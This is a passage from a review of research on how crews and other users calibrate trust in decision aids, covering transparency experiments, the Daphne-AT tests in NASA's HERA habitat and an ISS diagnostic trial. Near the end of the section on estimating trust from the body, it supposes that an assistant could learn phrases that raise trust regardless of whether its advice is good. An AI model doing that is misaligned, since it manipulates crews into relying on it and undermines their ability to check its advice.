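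Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a vehicle task with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Every student used both a low-transparency and a high-transparency display, and half also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. High transparency made the students faster and more accurate, and lowered their workload. The confidence labels brought no overall benefit. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice.

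A confidence rating changes how willing people are to accept advice, but gives them nothing to check. An astronaut who reads "70% confident that the valve is stuck" could hesitate, but one who reads "The loop stayed cold after the bypass command" knows which gauge to look at. An explanation given beforehand can remove a mistaken objection, such as the belief that the aid ignores a rule, but cannot reveal an error in a particular recommendation.

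Professionals can misuse confidence ratings too. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many said they rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. For example, if an aid choosing between two options is right 60% of the time at low confidence, a pilot who always does the opposite will be right only 40% of the time.

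Low confidence might still be a useful signal to examine the evidence more closely. Tatasciore and colleagues looked for this effect, but the labels did not make the high-transparency display more helpful. A finer scale might work better than two labels, although their paper cites experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which percentages and odds did not help either. The language models tested by de Curtò and colleagues reported almost as much confidence when wrong as when right, and no display format could make those confidence ratings informative.

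### The costs of explanation

Reading an explanation can be worth the time if it saves people from working something out themselves. Gegoff and colleagues think their high-transparency display was faster to use because it used symbols and charts, whereas many earlier studies had added text.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical fields, published from 2000 to the start of 2021. Transparency usually helped or made no difference, and most experiments that measured workload found no increase. In one of the two exceptions, people looked at the display for longer. In the other, the experimenters blamed the extra text. People in another experiment took longer to respond to an aid's proposals.

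A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency improved accuracy and speed and made people depend more on automation. Pharmer and colleagues describe the accuracy gain it found as large in one passage and small to medium in another, so the size of the effect is unclear from their summary.

The experiments most relevant to spacecraft took place in a simulated nuclear control room with licensed operators. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, Skraaning and Jamieson first displayed the automation's activity beside the components it controlled. Operators responded faster to problems, noticed more of them and reported a lower workload. In a later experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant, and separate screens showed its activities. Operators with these screens noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less information. They may have been watching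 the agent instead of the plant. If so, an assistant should put its explanation of a cooling fault beside the coolant gauges, so that a crew can read it while watching the loop.

Explanations can help some people check advice, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing and lead others to stop checking. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency led people to accept more wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from right advice. In two of Tatasciore's earlier studies, transparency made people better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree with the advice.

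This risk is probably greater with a language model. In the vehicle task, the display exposed the Recommender's mistakes, for example by showing no symbol for a thunderstorm the Recommender had overlooked. A language model could support a false diagnosis with accurate sensor readings and omit the one that contradicts it. The vehicle experiments did not test such explanations, so they may overestimate how much a crew would benefit from a language model's account of its own reasoning.

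### Does the person improve on the aid?

Most transparency experiments compare one display with another, so they don't show whether the person and the aid together do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It expresses each comparison as Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

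People working with AI did better than people working alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g = -0.23$). Neither explanations nor confidence ratings made a significant difference. Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$).

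Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used AI that was 73% accurate on two different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

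People using a decision aid can be less accurate than the aid alone, even when they know how accurate it is. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 people decide whether two photographs showed the same person. They were right 82% of the time alone and 91% of the time on 40 pairs judged with an aid that they knew to be 95% accurate. They would have done better by accepting all of the aid's answers, and those who trusted it more improved more.

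That result also shows the limits of accuracy as a goal. Someone who accepts every answer from a 95% accurate aid scores 95% but catches none of its errors. This may be the best policy for sorting photographs, but it would be a bad one aboard a spacecraft if one of the aid's rare mistakes was a recommendation to vent a good gas supply.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.35$). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone.

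This time, explanations were associated with larger average gains over people working alone. This does not mean that people caught more errors, because if the AI is usually better than its users, an explanation can raise their scores by leading them to agree with the AI more often. The analysis was exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and humans checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis covers many kinds of task, so it is only indirect evidence about a language model that diagnoses faults.

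Whether explanations help may depend on whether people find out how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 of its 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each decision. When participants had both explanations and this feedback, person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone on average ($g = 0.30$), although the uncertainty range included zero. When they had explanations without feedback, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.31$).

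None of those papers varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about the experiments may explain the difference. The idea is still plausible, because people can learn which explanations to doubt only by discovering that some were wrong. Participants in the 2023 vehicle experiment received feedback after every mission, which may be one reason the better display helped them.

A crew would get little feedback of this kind from real faults in flight, because urgent faults are rare and a successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was right. Most of it would have to come from simulators, before launch and during the flight.

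### Judging before seeing the advice

Another way to protect a person's judgement is to have them record their answer before the tool shows its recommendation. This *commit-first* design keeps the two opinions independent. Carragher and colleagues cite earlier research in which statistically combining separate human and computer judgements of faces produced large gains. People who saw the computer's answer before giving their own did not gain as much.

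The accuracies from the face-matching experiment show why it is valuable for a person and an aid to make independent mistakes. Suppose the person is right 82% of the time, the aid is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

- They agree in 79% of cases, and only about one in 90 of those shared answers is wrong.
- They disagree in 21% of cases, which include about four-fifths of the aid's mistakes.

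The crew would therefore know to spend its limited time on the disagreements. If a further test settled 95% of them correctly, overall accuracy would reach 98%, higher than that of either the person or the aid alone.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because cases that are hard for a person are often hard for software too. A disagreement also helps only if the crew has a way to settle it. In this example, the aid is right in four out of five disagreements, so a person who always kept their first answer would be back at 82%. Carragher's participants saw the aid's answer before they gave their own, so the experiment does not show how people would behave after committing to an answer.

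In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing the recommendation altogether. In this version of the vehicle task, 142 students worked half the time with recommendations and half without. With recommendations, they chose the right vehicle more often and faster, but were worse at recognising when the system's information was inaccurate. Extra information improved their choices significantly only when it came with a recommendation.

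Recommendations thus made people less alert to bad data but more accurate overall. Benk and Miller similarly found that people needed less evidence to accept a conclusion when the AI recommended it. A commit-first design might preserve both alertness and accuracy, because people would examine the data before receiving the advice. Like Miller's evaluative AI, it would suit slow faults better than sudden alarms. It also requires someone who knows the equipment. If the only astronaut awake has never studied it, their first answer will be little better than a guess.

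### From students to astronauts

Twelve of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed tested people who were not experts in the task. Astronauts know their ship far better than a student knows an invented military mission, so they should catch more errors. But a small crew also has to work outside its specialities, and a pilot treating a kidney stone may be closer to a novice than an expert.

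The stakes also differ, with effects that are hard to predict. A participant in the 2023 vehicle experiment could earn a bonus of up to 18 Australian dollars and lost nothing serious by accepting bad advice. Danger might make an astronaut check the advice more carefully, or leave them too little time and attention to check it.

Those participants learned the task and the display from two 20-minute videos and 20 practice missions. Astronauts train for years, which should help them read a more complex display, but when a fault occurs they may not have used the display for months.

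The difference in length of use is probably the greatest obstacle to applying these numbers to spaceflight. The vehicle experiment took two and a half hours, and even the better aid erred about once every ten missions. People using the high-transparency display already caught fewer errors from that aid than from the worse one. An astronaut might see correct advice for a year before the first serious mistake and, by Bainbridge's argument about monitoring, would probably be even less likely to notice it. The laboratory's 65% refusal rate could therefore be too high for a routine system late in a mission, even though astronauts have more expertise.

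Real faults also rarely offer two options and a known right answer. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes measures for electricity control rooms, where operators can prevent an overload in many ways. These include the time an operator takes, the number of changes they make and how far the grid remains outside its limits, with heart rate variability as a sign of workload. The method had been tried with only one participant in a pilot study, so only its measures are useful here. Researchers could score a crew's response to a simulated cooling failure in the same way, giving both right and wrong advice to see how much relying on the tool helps or harms the ship.

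## Simulated missions: performance and trust with an assistant

Simulated missions test decision aids in conditions closer to real use. Trained people spend weeks in a closed habitat, repair staged faults with and without an assistant, and rate how much they trust it. A team at Texas A&M University tested its assistant, Daphne-AT, in the laboratory and in a NASA habitat. It helped students a great deal but did not save trained crews a significant amount of time.

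### How trust forms

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This attitude can differ from how the person acts. An astronaut may distrust an assistant but follow its advice because nobody else is awake to ask, or trust it and still check the gauge out of habit. As the subtitle *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* indicates, Lee and See wanted people's trust to match what the automation can do, rather than be as high as possible.

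Hoff and Bashir (2015) classify trust by its origin. Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski apply this scheme to spaceflight software in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*.

- *Dispositional trust* is a person's general readiness to trust automation, before they have met the tool.
- *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, such as the workload, and on the person's mood or expertise at the time.
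- *Learned trust* comes from experience with the tool itself.

An astronaut who likes new technology may start out trusting an assistant, rely on it more in a busy emergency, and become wary after it misdiagnoses a pump. Only the last of these changes, which is learned trust, can reflect the assistant's reliability, because the other two kinds of trust would be much the same for a good assistant and a bad one. Even learned trust may not match reliability, since it also depends on how attractive and easy to use people find the assistant.

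Good calibration therefore requires accurate expectations for each type of fault, not just on average. Suppose an assistant is right about 95% of electrical faults and 55% of coolant faults, and the crew meets equal numbers of each. One astronaut expects it to be right 75% of the time on both. Another expects 90% on electrical faults and 60% on coolant faults. Both astronauts' expectations average 75%, which matches the assistant's average accuracy. But the first astronaut is off by 20 percentage points on each type of fault, and the second by only five. The first will reject too many electrical diagnoses and accept too many coolant ones.

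### Measuring trust

Most of the studies below measure trust with a questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. People rate how far they agree with 12 statements about a system, some positive (it is dependable) and some negative (it is deceptive). A questionnaire lets researchers ask about trust directly, but answering it interrupts the work, and a score taken at the end misses any changes during the task.

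Researchers can instead observe behaviour, as in the laboratory experiments on reliance. They can record how often people accept advice, how often they open the evidence and how long they read it. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, point out that workload, fatigue and situation awareness also affect this behaviour. An astronaut who skips the evidence may trust the tool completely or may be busy.

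Sensors can continuously record signals from the heart, skin, eyes or scalp without interrupting anyone, but they do not measure trust directly. Researchers ask people to rate their trust, then look for signals that predict the ratings, so the accuracy of the ratings limits the accuracy of the estimate.

A high score on any of these measures does not show that trust is well calibrated. A trust rating of six out of seven is reasonable for a tool that is nearly always right but would be dangerous for one that is right half the time. To test calibration, an experimenter has to vary the tool's reliability and see whether people's trust and behaviour change accordingly.

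### How Daphne-AT handles a fault

Daphne-AT covers a habitat's life support systems, such as those that control oxygen and carbon dioxide. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) and Texas A&M Engineering describe how it works.

1. It receives a live stream of readings and alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range.
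2. It proposes causes that could explain the abnormal readings.
3. It looks up what to do in a *knowledge graph*, a network of several hundred items and the links between them. The graph connects each piece of equipment to the faults it can have, and each fault to the procedures that resolve it.
4. The person chooses a procedure and carries it out.

The team took most of the graph from procedures for earlier simulated missions in the same habitat. That makes the advice traceable, but a fault with no written procedure would probably be missing from the graph.

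The first version also could not use information from the crew. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of readings that fit both a clogged filter and a broken sensor. An astronaut could find out which it was by inspecting the filter, but had no way to enter the result. The team set out to build a version that would request the inspection and revise its diagnosis. The Bioastronautics and Human Performance lab's *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Treatment during Long Duration Exploration Missions* also lists explaining recommendations and starting conversations unprompted among the more advanced functions.

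### Large gains with students

After a pilot study with five people (Selva, 2021), the Daphne-AT team ran a laboratory experiment with 12. Josan, Dutta and colleagues report in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* that the participants had backgrounds in science or engineering and an average age of about 25. Each worked through five life-support faults with Daphne-AT and five without it, under time pressure. NASA's habitat simulator generated the faults, and the participants made the repairs in a virtual 3D model.

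| Average per participant | Without Daphne-AT | With Daphne-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 66.0 | 45.5 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 4.41 | 5.19 |

The differences in faults resolved and workload were both significant (p = 0.002), and participants also took less time with the assistant. The improvement in situation awareness just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.052). In 2022, Selva and colleagues counted it among the significant improvements, but Texas A&M Engineering later said situation awareness had not changed significantly. Two parts of the situation awareness questionnaire did improve, with participants reporting that they understood the situation better and that it demanded less of their attention. These were self-ratings, so someone who confidently believed a false diagnosis would also report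 a good understanding.

Participants solved 82% of the faults with Daphne-AT and 54% without it. Differences in ability between people cannot explain this large gain, because every participant worked under both conditions. The comparison does not show whether the alert, the diagnosis, or just having the right procedure available helped. More than 70% of participants considered the assistant reliable and trustworthy, but these figures do not show what participants would have done when it was wrong.

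### Less help for trained crews

NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a habitat at the Johnson Space Center where four people live for 45 days at a time. In the first mission with Daphne-AT, from October to December 2021, each crew member first worked alone on six faults, three with the assistant and three without. The four then worked as a group on six harder faults, again with the assistant for half of them.

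Eight crews of engineers, pilots and other professionals eventually took part. Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne-AT did not significantly affect how long they took to resolve faults. It gives no times, so the size of any difference is unknown. The Bioastronautics and Human Performance lab's *Publications* page lists the HERA results for Daphne-AT only as workshop talks and posters in its entries for 2022 to 2026.

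HERA crews also tested aids for planning their own day in *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*. The half of the 16 crew members who had the aids finished 20% faster and broke 33% fewer scheduling rules than the other half. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few people, the study could have missed a useful benefit.

Small sample size is a less convincing explanation for the lack of a clear time saving with Daphne-AT in HERA. A p-value of 0.002 from only 12 students means that the benefit was large compared with how much it varied between students. If the benefit in HERA had been equally large and consistent, 32 people would almost certainly have been enough to detect it. This inference is rough, because the students' p-value is for the number of faults resolved and the HERA result is for time, but the saving in HERA was probably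 smaller, even if it was not zero.

Selva, who led the project, attributes part of the difference to experience. An assistant may save experienced people less time because they already find faults quickly. Suppose a student needs 12 minutes to find the cause of a fault and eight to repair it. An assistant that halves the search time cuts the total from 20 minutes to 14, a saving of 30%. A trained engineer might find the cause in three minutes and also need eight for the repair, so the same assistant would cut the total from 11 minutes to 9.5, a saving of 14%.

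He also points to training, since the HERA crews had more time with Daphne-AT and more opportunities to resolve different faults. Practice with the assistant should make crews faster when they have it, but practice with the faults should also make them faster without it, because a fault they solved with help in the second week is easier to solve alone in the fifth. Training explains the missing benefit only if practice with the faults had the larger effect. If it did, the benefit should have been larger in each crew's early sessions than in its late ones, which the team could check from its records.

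Another possible explanation is that Daphne-AT helped the students mainly by finding the right page of the procedures, which trained crews could do for themselves. The outline of Selva's interview in This Week in Space's *More AI in Space* (2025) lists "Emergency Charts vs. AI" among the real-world limitations, which fits this explanation but is hardly evidence for it.

An experiment on AMADEE-24, a simulated Mars mission, was better designed to answer this question. The Austrian Space Forum's *Staying Alive!* (2024) reports that crew members maintained a simulated photobioreactor, a device that grows microorganisms using light. They worked under four conditions, including no support, an AI chatbot, and contact with human mission support. The interface guided them through the tasks with procedure manuals. If everyone had the manuals, any advantage of the chatbot over no support must have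 come from something else.

The habitat may also have made Daphne-AT less useful. Dutta and colleagues had intended the crew to talk to it, but crew members with their hands full of hardware needed to speak without touching a screen, and the software had no wake word to signal that someone was addressing it. Speech recognition was also much worse than in the laboratory, probably because of echo, and the team had to add a dictionary for words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too". They eventually dropped the language interface for that HERA campaign.

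Experience seems the most plausible of these explanations, because it would reduce the assistant's benefit with any interface. This explanation would also make the students' results relevant to a real mission, where astronauts will sometimes have to repair systems outside their speciality. However, Daphne-AT mostly covers faults that have written procedures, which are the faults a crew is most likely to have practised.

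### Trust in Daphne-AT

*Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) gives trust scores for the 12 students and the 16 people in the first four HERA crews. The students averaged 30.67. The HERA crew members averaged 25.95 after working alone and 30.60 after working as a group. The conference abstract omits the scale's range, so these scores can be compared with each other but not with scores from other studies.

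In *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy*, a companion abstract, Josan calls the students novices and the HERA crews experts. It would be tempting to conclude that experts trust the assistant less, but the scores do not support this. The uncertainty (standard error) in each average is about three points, which makes the uncertainty in the difference between students and crew members working alone

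$$\sqrt{2.83^2 + 3.03^2} \approx 4.1$$

The difference is 4.7 points, little more than one standard error, and could easily be due to chance. The higher score for groups is also hard to interpret. If all the missions followed the first mission's plan, the group sessions came later and had harder faults, so group work, practice and difficulty all changed together.

Trust in the assistant was not clearly lower in HERA than in the laboratory, although the assistant saved no significant time in HERA. This does not show that the crews trusted it too much, because even a perfectly reliable tool may save no time if its users already know the answer. Judging whether trust matched the assistant's reliability would require data on its accuracy in each setting and on what people did when it erred.

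The same team later varied the assistant's accuracy directly. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 people to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed faults in one session with explanations and in another without. Accuracy significantly affected their performance, workload and confidence in their own answers. It did not significantly affect their trust in the assistant, but explanations raised that trust.

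This pattern is worrying because well-calibrated trust should depend mainly on accuracy. The result is tentative, though, because each accuracy level had only about ten people, and comparing different people is a much less sensitive test than comparing the same person with and without explanations. Trust did follow reliability in the larger vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which gave participants feedback. People can evidently calibrate their trust under some conditions, but seeing a tool make mistakes does not guarantee that they will.

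### A scheduler that people liked

Flight controllers currently write astronauts' schedules. With Playbook, a NASA planning tool, a crew member drags activities onto a timeline, and the software marks any activity that breaks a rule in red. Marquez and colleagues had 31 people use it remotely. One group filled a nearly empty day with 24 activities, and the other rearranged a day that was already mostly full. Each person did this nine times and had to finish with no rule violations.

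Trust averaged 5.94 out of 7 and was almost identical in the two groups. Agreement with the positive statements, such as that the tool was dependable, averaged 5.40. Agreement with the negative ones averaged 1.27, which becomes 6.73 when reversed. Much of the high overall score therefore came from people denying that the tool was deceptive or underhanded. This makes the score less impressive, because few people would suspect a timeline tool of either.

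Marquez and colleagues then looked for what might explain participants' trust. Trust did not correlate significantly with their general readiness to trust automation, confidence with technology, workload or planning experience, but the study could not test planning experience well because the participants had little of it. Trust did correlate with usability, including how attractive ($r = 0.69$), dependable ($0.67$), efficient ($0.64$) and novel ($0.51$) people found the software.

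The researchers conclude that trust in Playbook was mostly learned and that ease of use may contribute a lot to it. They recommend usability as a way to promote trust and perhaps calibrate it. The link between trust and dependability is unsurprising, since the trust questionnaire measures nearly the same thing. The link with attractiveness is harder to explain this way. Squaring the correlation gives 0.48, so differences in how attractive people found the software account for about half of the variation in trust. Playbook was equally reliable for everyone, so its reliability could not have caused that variation.

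People may come to like a tool because they trust it, so a pleasant interface does not necessarily cause trust. If it does, it can worsen calibration as easily as improve it. Suppose a better design adds one point to everyone's trust. That corrects an error if the tool deserves a 6 and gets a 5, but creates one if the tool deserves a 3 and already gets a 3. Usability is still worth having, because people cannot benefit from evidence they can't find. To test whether it misleads them, researchers could give people a pleasant and an awkward version of both a reliable and an unreliable tool. If the pleasant version raises trust equally in both tools, it is raising trust regardless of reliability.

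People can also judge more easily whether to trust Playbook's checks than whether to trust a diagnosis, because they can compare the schedule with the rule themselves. Marquez and colleagues warn that automation bias and errors may increase as such tools take over more of the planning.

### Estimating trust from the body

If software could estimate how much a crew member trusted it, it might adapt, for example by showing more evidence to someone who seemed about to accept a doubtful diagnosis. Rindfuss and colleagues at the University of Colorado tested whether such an estimate is possible. Twelve people reviewed classifications from a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. They could accept each one without opening the images, or open them and then agree or disagree.

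After a training session, each participant worked with a different version of the system on each of four separate days. Each version was right either 67% or 84% of the time and gave explanations in either terse or natural language. Every 45 seconds the task paused and participants moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system, which produced 2,304 ratings in total.

The participants wore sensors for heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, electrical activity in the brain and oxygen in the brain's blood. The researchers combined these signals with button clicks and personality questionnaires to get 680 possible predictors, and kept about 320 on average. They fitted a linear model to five of the six trials from each session and tested it on the sixth. Their measure of success was

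$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a trust rating, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average rating. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The Colorado model scored 0.64. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, its typical error was about 0.13, compared with roughly 0.21 for guessing the average.

The model already had data on each person from the same session, which made the test easier than it sounds. Some participants gave consistently high or low ratings, so a model can score well by identifying the person. When the researchers tested it on new people, its predictions got worse. It also did worse on participants whose trust changed sharply, although those changes are what an adaptive assistant would most need to detect. One of the behavioural measures was a self-report, in which participants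 said after each trial how much they had relied on the system.

Even for familiar people, the model's typical error of 0.13 is large for this purpose. If trust ratings could be read as expected accuracy, that error would be nearly as large as the 17-percentage-point gap between the experiment's two reliability levels. The same gap separates trusting the better system correctly from trusting the worse one too much.

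The model made its estimates afterwards, not in real time. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could realistically wear all six sensors at work, and hope that one or two would be enough. The button clicks may be more promising. It is easy to record whether an astronaut opened the evidence before accepting the advice, and this matters for safety regardless of how the astronaut feels about the tool.

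Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to spaceflight in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*. Ten students supervised a simulated robot arm on the ISS as it placed coloured cubes, representing supplies, on a rack. The arm's accuracy was either 90% or 30%. The students moved a slider to report their trust whenever they liked, while a 62-electrode cap recorded their brain activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG).

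Earlier studies mostly used the strength of the signal at each electrode. Bales and colleagues also measured how closely activity in distant brain regions was synchronised, and report that these network measures predicted trust better. This supports their hypothesis about which EEG measures to use, but it is weaker evidence for a tool that a crew could use. They fitted a separate model to each person, so every astronaut would have to supply their own training data. The difference between 90% and 30% is also far more obvious than the rare errors of a good assistant.

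Letting people decide when to report their trust avoids interruptions, but it only captures moments when they noticed a change in that trust. It can therefore miss automation bias, which tends to develop when nothing seems to have changed and the person has stopped thinking about the tool.

Researchers have also predicted trust ratings from people's words and tone of voice as they talk to an agent. This method would need no electrodes, but using it in a real habitat would require better speech recordings than those made in HERA.

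To determine whether a person trusts it too much, an assistant must estimate both the person's trust and its own likelihood of being wrong in the case at hand. The stated confidence of the language models that de Curtò and colleagues tested did not indicate how likely they were to be wrong, so an assistant built on them could detect high trust but not determine whether to discourage it. Designers would also need to prevent the software from learning which phrases raise trust and using them regardless of whether its advice is good.

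### Practical ways to calibrate trust

Mission planners have simpler options than sensors, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

*Training on failures* would let a crew see the assistant's typical mistakes before one has real consequences. An instructor could feed Daphne-AT a false sensor reading, let it recommend the wrong procedure, and then show the crew which gauge would have revealed the error. Ordinary practice may not include any mistakes. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a crew that works through 40 simulated faults will see two mistakes on average, but about one crew in eight will see none ($0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$). Instructors therefore have to add failures, and must tell the crew the true error rate so that they don't trust the tool too little.

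None of the studies above compared crews with and without such training. In the 2025 experiment by Dutta and colleagues, people who worked with a less accurate assistant did not trust it significantly less, which is a reason to explain each failure during training rather than merely include it. The Colorado participants practised on a version that was always right, and the researchers told them so. This is a good way to teach a task but would prepare a crew poorly for an assistant that makes mistakes.

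*Feedback on past accuracy* has somewhat better support, though the evidence, from the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, is only suggestive. On a spacecraft, the assistant could show its past accuracy for each type of fault beside each diagnosis. A single overall percentage would encourage crew members to make the same mistake as the astronaut who expected 75% accuracy on everything.

When an assistant's record is divided into categories, each category has few cases, so the record must also show how weak that evidence is. An assistant that has been right on all ten coolant faults so far could have a true accuracy of only 74%, because a tool with that accuracy would get ten in a row right about one time in 20. The display should therefore give the count, "ten of ten", rather than "100%". Simulated faults can add to the record, provided the crew can see which results came from a simulator.

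Practice without the tool should preserve the skill needed to notice its mistakes, as Bainbridge argued, but planners would need to know how quickly a crew's skill fades and how much practice prevents it. They could measure both by building on the Daphne-AT experiments, in which everyone solved some faults with the assistant and some without. If a crew repeated that comparison every month of a long simulated mission, a falling score without the assistant would show that skill was fading. A second crew could always work with the assistant until a final test without it, and comparing the two crews' scores on that test would show how much the monthly practice had helped.

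The same sessions would directly help with calibration. If an astronaut knows that she resolves nine in ten air-supply faults by herself but only four in ten cooling faults, she has a reason to question the assistant on air-supply faults and to ask for more evidence or a second opinion on cooling faults.

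## Trials in orbit and the views of astronauts

Few decision aids have reached orbit, and for most of them the only public records are announcements. The exception is a NASA trial on the ISS in which astronauts managed equipment that ground controllers normally handle. The trial used conventional diagnostic software, not a language model, and its designers published both the software's errors and the crew's.

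### Managing a water analyser from the station

The Total Organic Carbon Analyzer (TOCA) checks the station's drinking water by measuring the carbon in it. Each analysis takes about three hours, and the crew runs one or two a week. Mission Control normally plans these runs, studies the results and troubleshoots the machine. *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station* (Frank, Iverson and colleagues) describes a seven-month trial, under way in January 2015, in which astronauts did much of this work with new software. The software also monitored the crew's 23 laptops, but the astronauts made little use of that feature.

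A scheduler recommended tasks that were due. A monitoring program, trained on earlier runs, flagged unusual readings, and a diagnostic program looked for the cause of a fault using a model of how the machine can fail. When something was wrong, the screen showed suggested next steps. The crew could also open diagrams of the parts, plots with the normal range shaded, and the reason for each scheduled task.

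The software could only recommend. Astronauts could reject its suggestions or request tasks it had not proposed, but they sent their own recommendations to the ground, where the team compared them with the flight controllers' decisions. The trial was closer to a supervised rehearsal than to the "complete test of crew autonomy" that Frank and colleagues call it, because the flight controllers were still doing their usual job in parallel.

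The crew used the software to assess the analyser 15 times and were right 14 times about whether it was working normally. The analyser had a problem in four of the 15 cases, and the crew noticed three of them. Someone who always answered "normal" would have been right 11 times, so the number of problems the crew noticed is more informative than their overall score. The score also doesn't measure whether they found the cause of each problem.

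The software processed more runs than the crew assessed.

| Software's task | Correct | What the score hides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the tasks that are due | 28 of 31 | Two of the three errors came from missing or late schedule data |
| Flag unusual runs | 52 of 59 | Five of its ten alerts were false, and it missed two aborted runs |
| Detect a fault | 59 of 59 | Only four runs had a fault |
| Diagnose the fault | 57 of 59 | It found the right cause of two of the four faults |

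A program that never diagnosed anything would have scored 93% (55 of 59) on the last task. The trial's headline figure of 88% is also easy to misread. In the abstract it is the combined success rate of software and crew, but in the conclusion it is a level the software exceeded across all its functions. The figure matches the monitoring program's score (52 of 59) and does not mean that a crew with this tool would solve 88% of its problems.

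### Two wrong diagnoses and a right one

One of the two misdiagnosed faults came from a bad buffer container, a failure the designers had not anticipated and so had not modelled. The software diagnosed an empty sample bag, although this sample had come through a hose, and recommended checking for water leaks. The crew recommended the same check. One case is not enough to tell whether this was automation bias or whether the crew simply had no better information.

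In the other, the analyser overheated because the cabin was too warm. The diagnostic program had no data on cabin temperature and attributed the overheating to the analyser's own chiller. The tool listed a warm cabin as a possible cause, but only in the text describing one of the plots, which the diagnostic program did not use. An astronaut might have felt the heat, so an on-screen question about cabin conditions could have helped.

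The tool worked best when the crew could check its answer by looking. During the first analysis of a bag sample, the machine stopped because the bag was underfilled. The astronaut used the software to find the cause, saw that the bag was empty, and called the ground with the correct next step. The same failure had previously taken several rounds of questions between the crew and Mission Control. The tool would save much more time if there were a long communication delay.

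Running the software in orbit also exposed a problem that ground testing had missed. Processing sometimes took six times as long as expected, and a monitoring program shut down tasks that were merely slow. But the trial covered only a small part of running a spacecraft. The crew spent at most ten minutes a week on it, and the two systems together produced 183 data items, compared with about 170,000 for the whole station. The trial had no communication delay, and four faults are far too few to estimate how often the software would be right.

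Two other trials on the station tested different parts of crew autonomy. *Utilization of the International Space Station for Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test (CAST)* reports on five scheduling sessions with one astronaut. Stetson, Haddock and Frank describe software that started up and shut down an equipment rack automatically. Ground controllers began each sequence, and a version that astronauts could start themselves was still to come.

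### CIMON

CIMON (Crew Interactive Mobile Companion), a free-flying assistant that astronauts could talk to, reached the ISS in 2018. It used IBM's Watson software to hold simple conversations and help with experiments. *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson) reports that it followed fixed scripts and depended on computers on Earth. Relying on Earth-based computers worked on the ISS but would not work near Mars.

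CIMON-2 followed in 2019. It could navigate by voice command and tried to detect the emotional tone of astronauts' speech. One aim was to find out whether such an assistant could reduce stress, according to Anderson's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (2026). Neither account gives an error rate or a measured effect on stress. CIMON showed that an assistant could operate in weightlessness and talk to a crew, but not that one could help them choose between risky options.

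### Language models on Tiangong and the ISS

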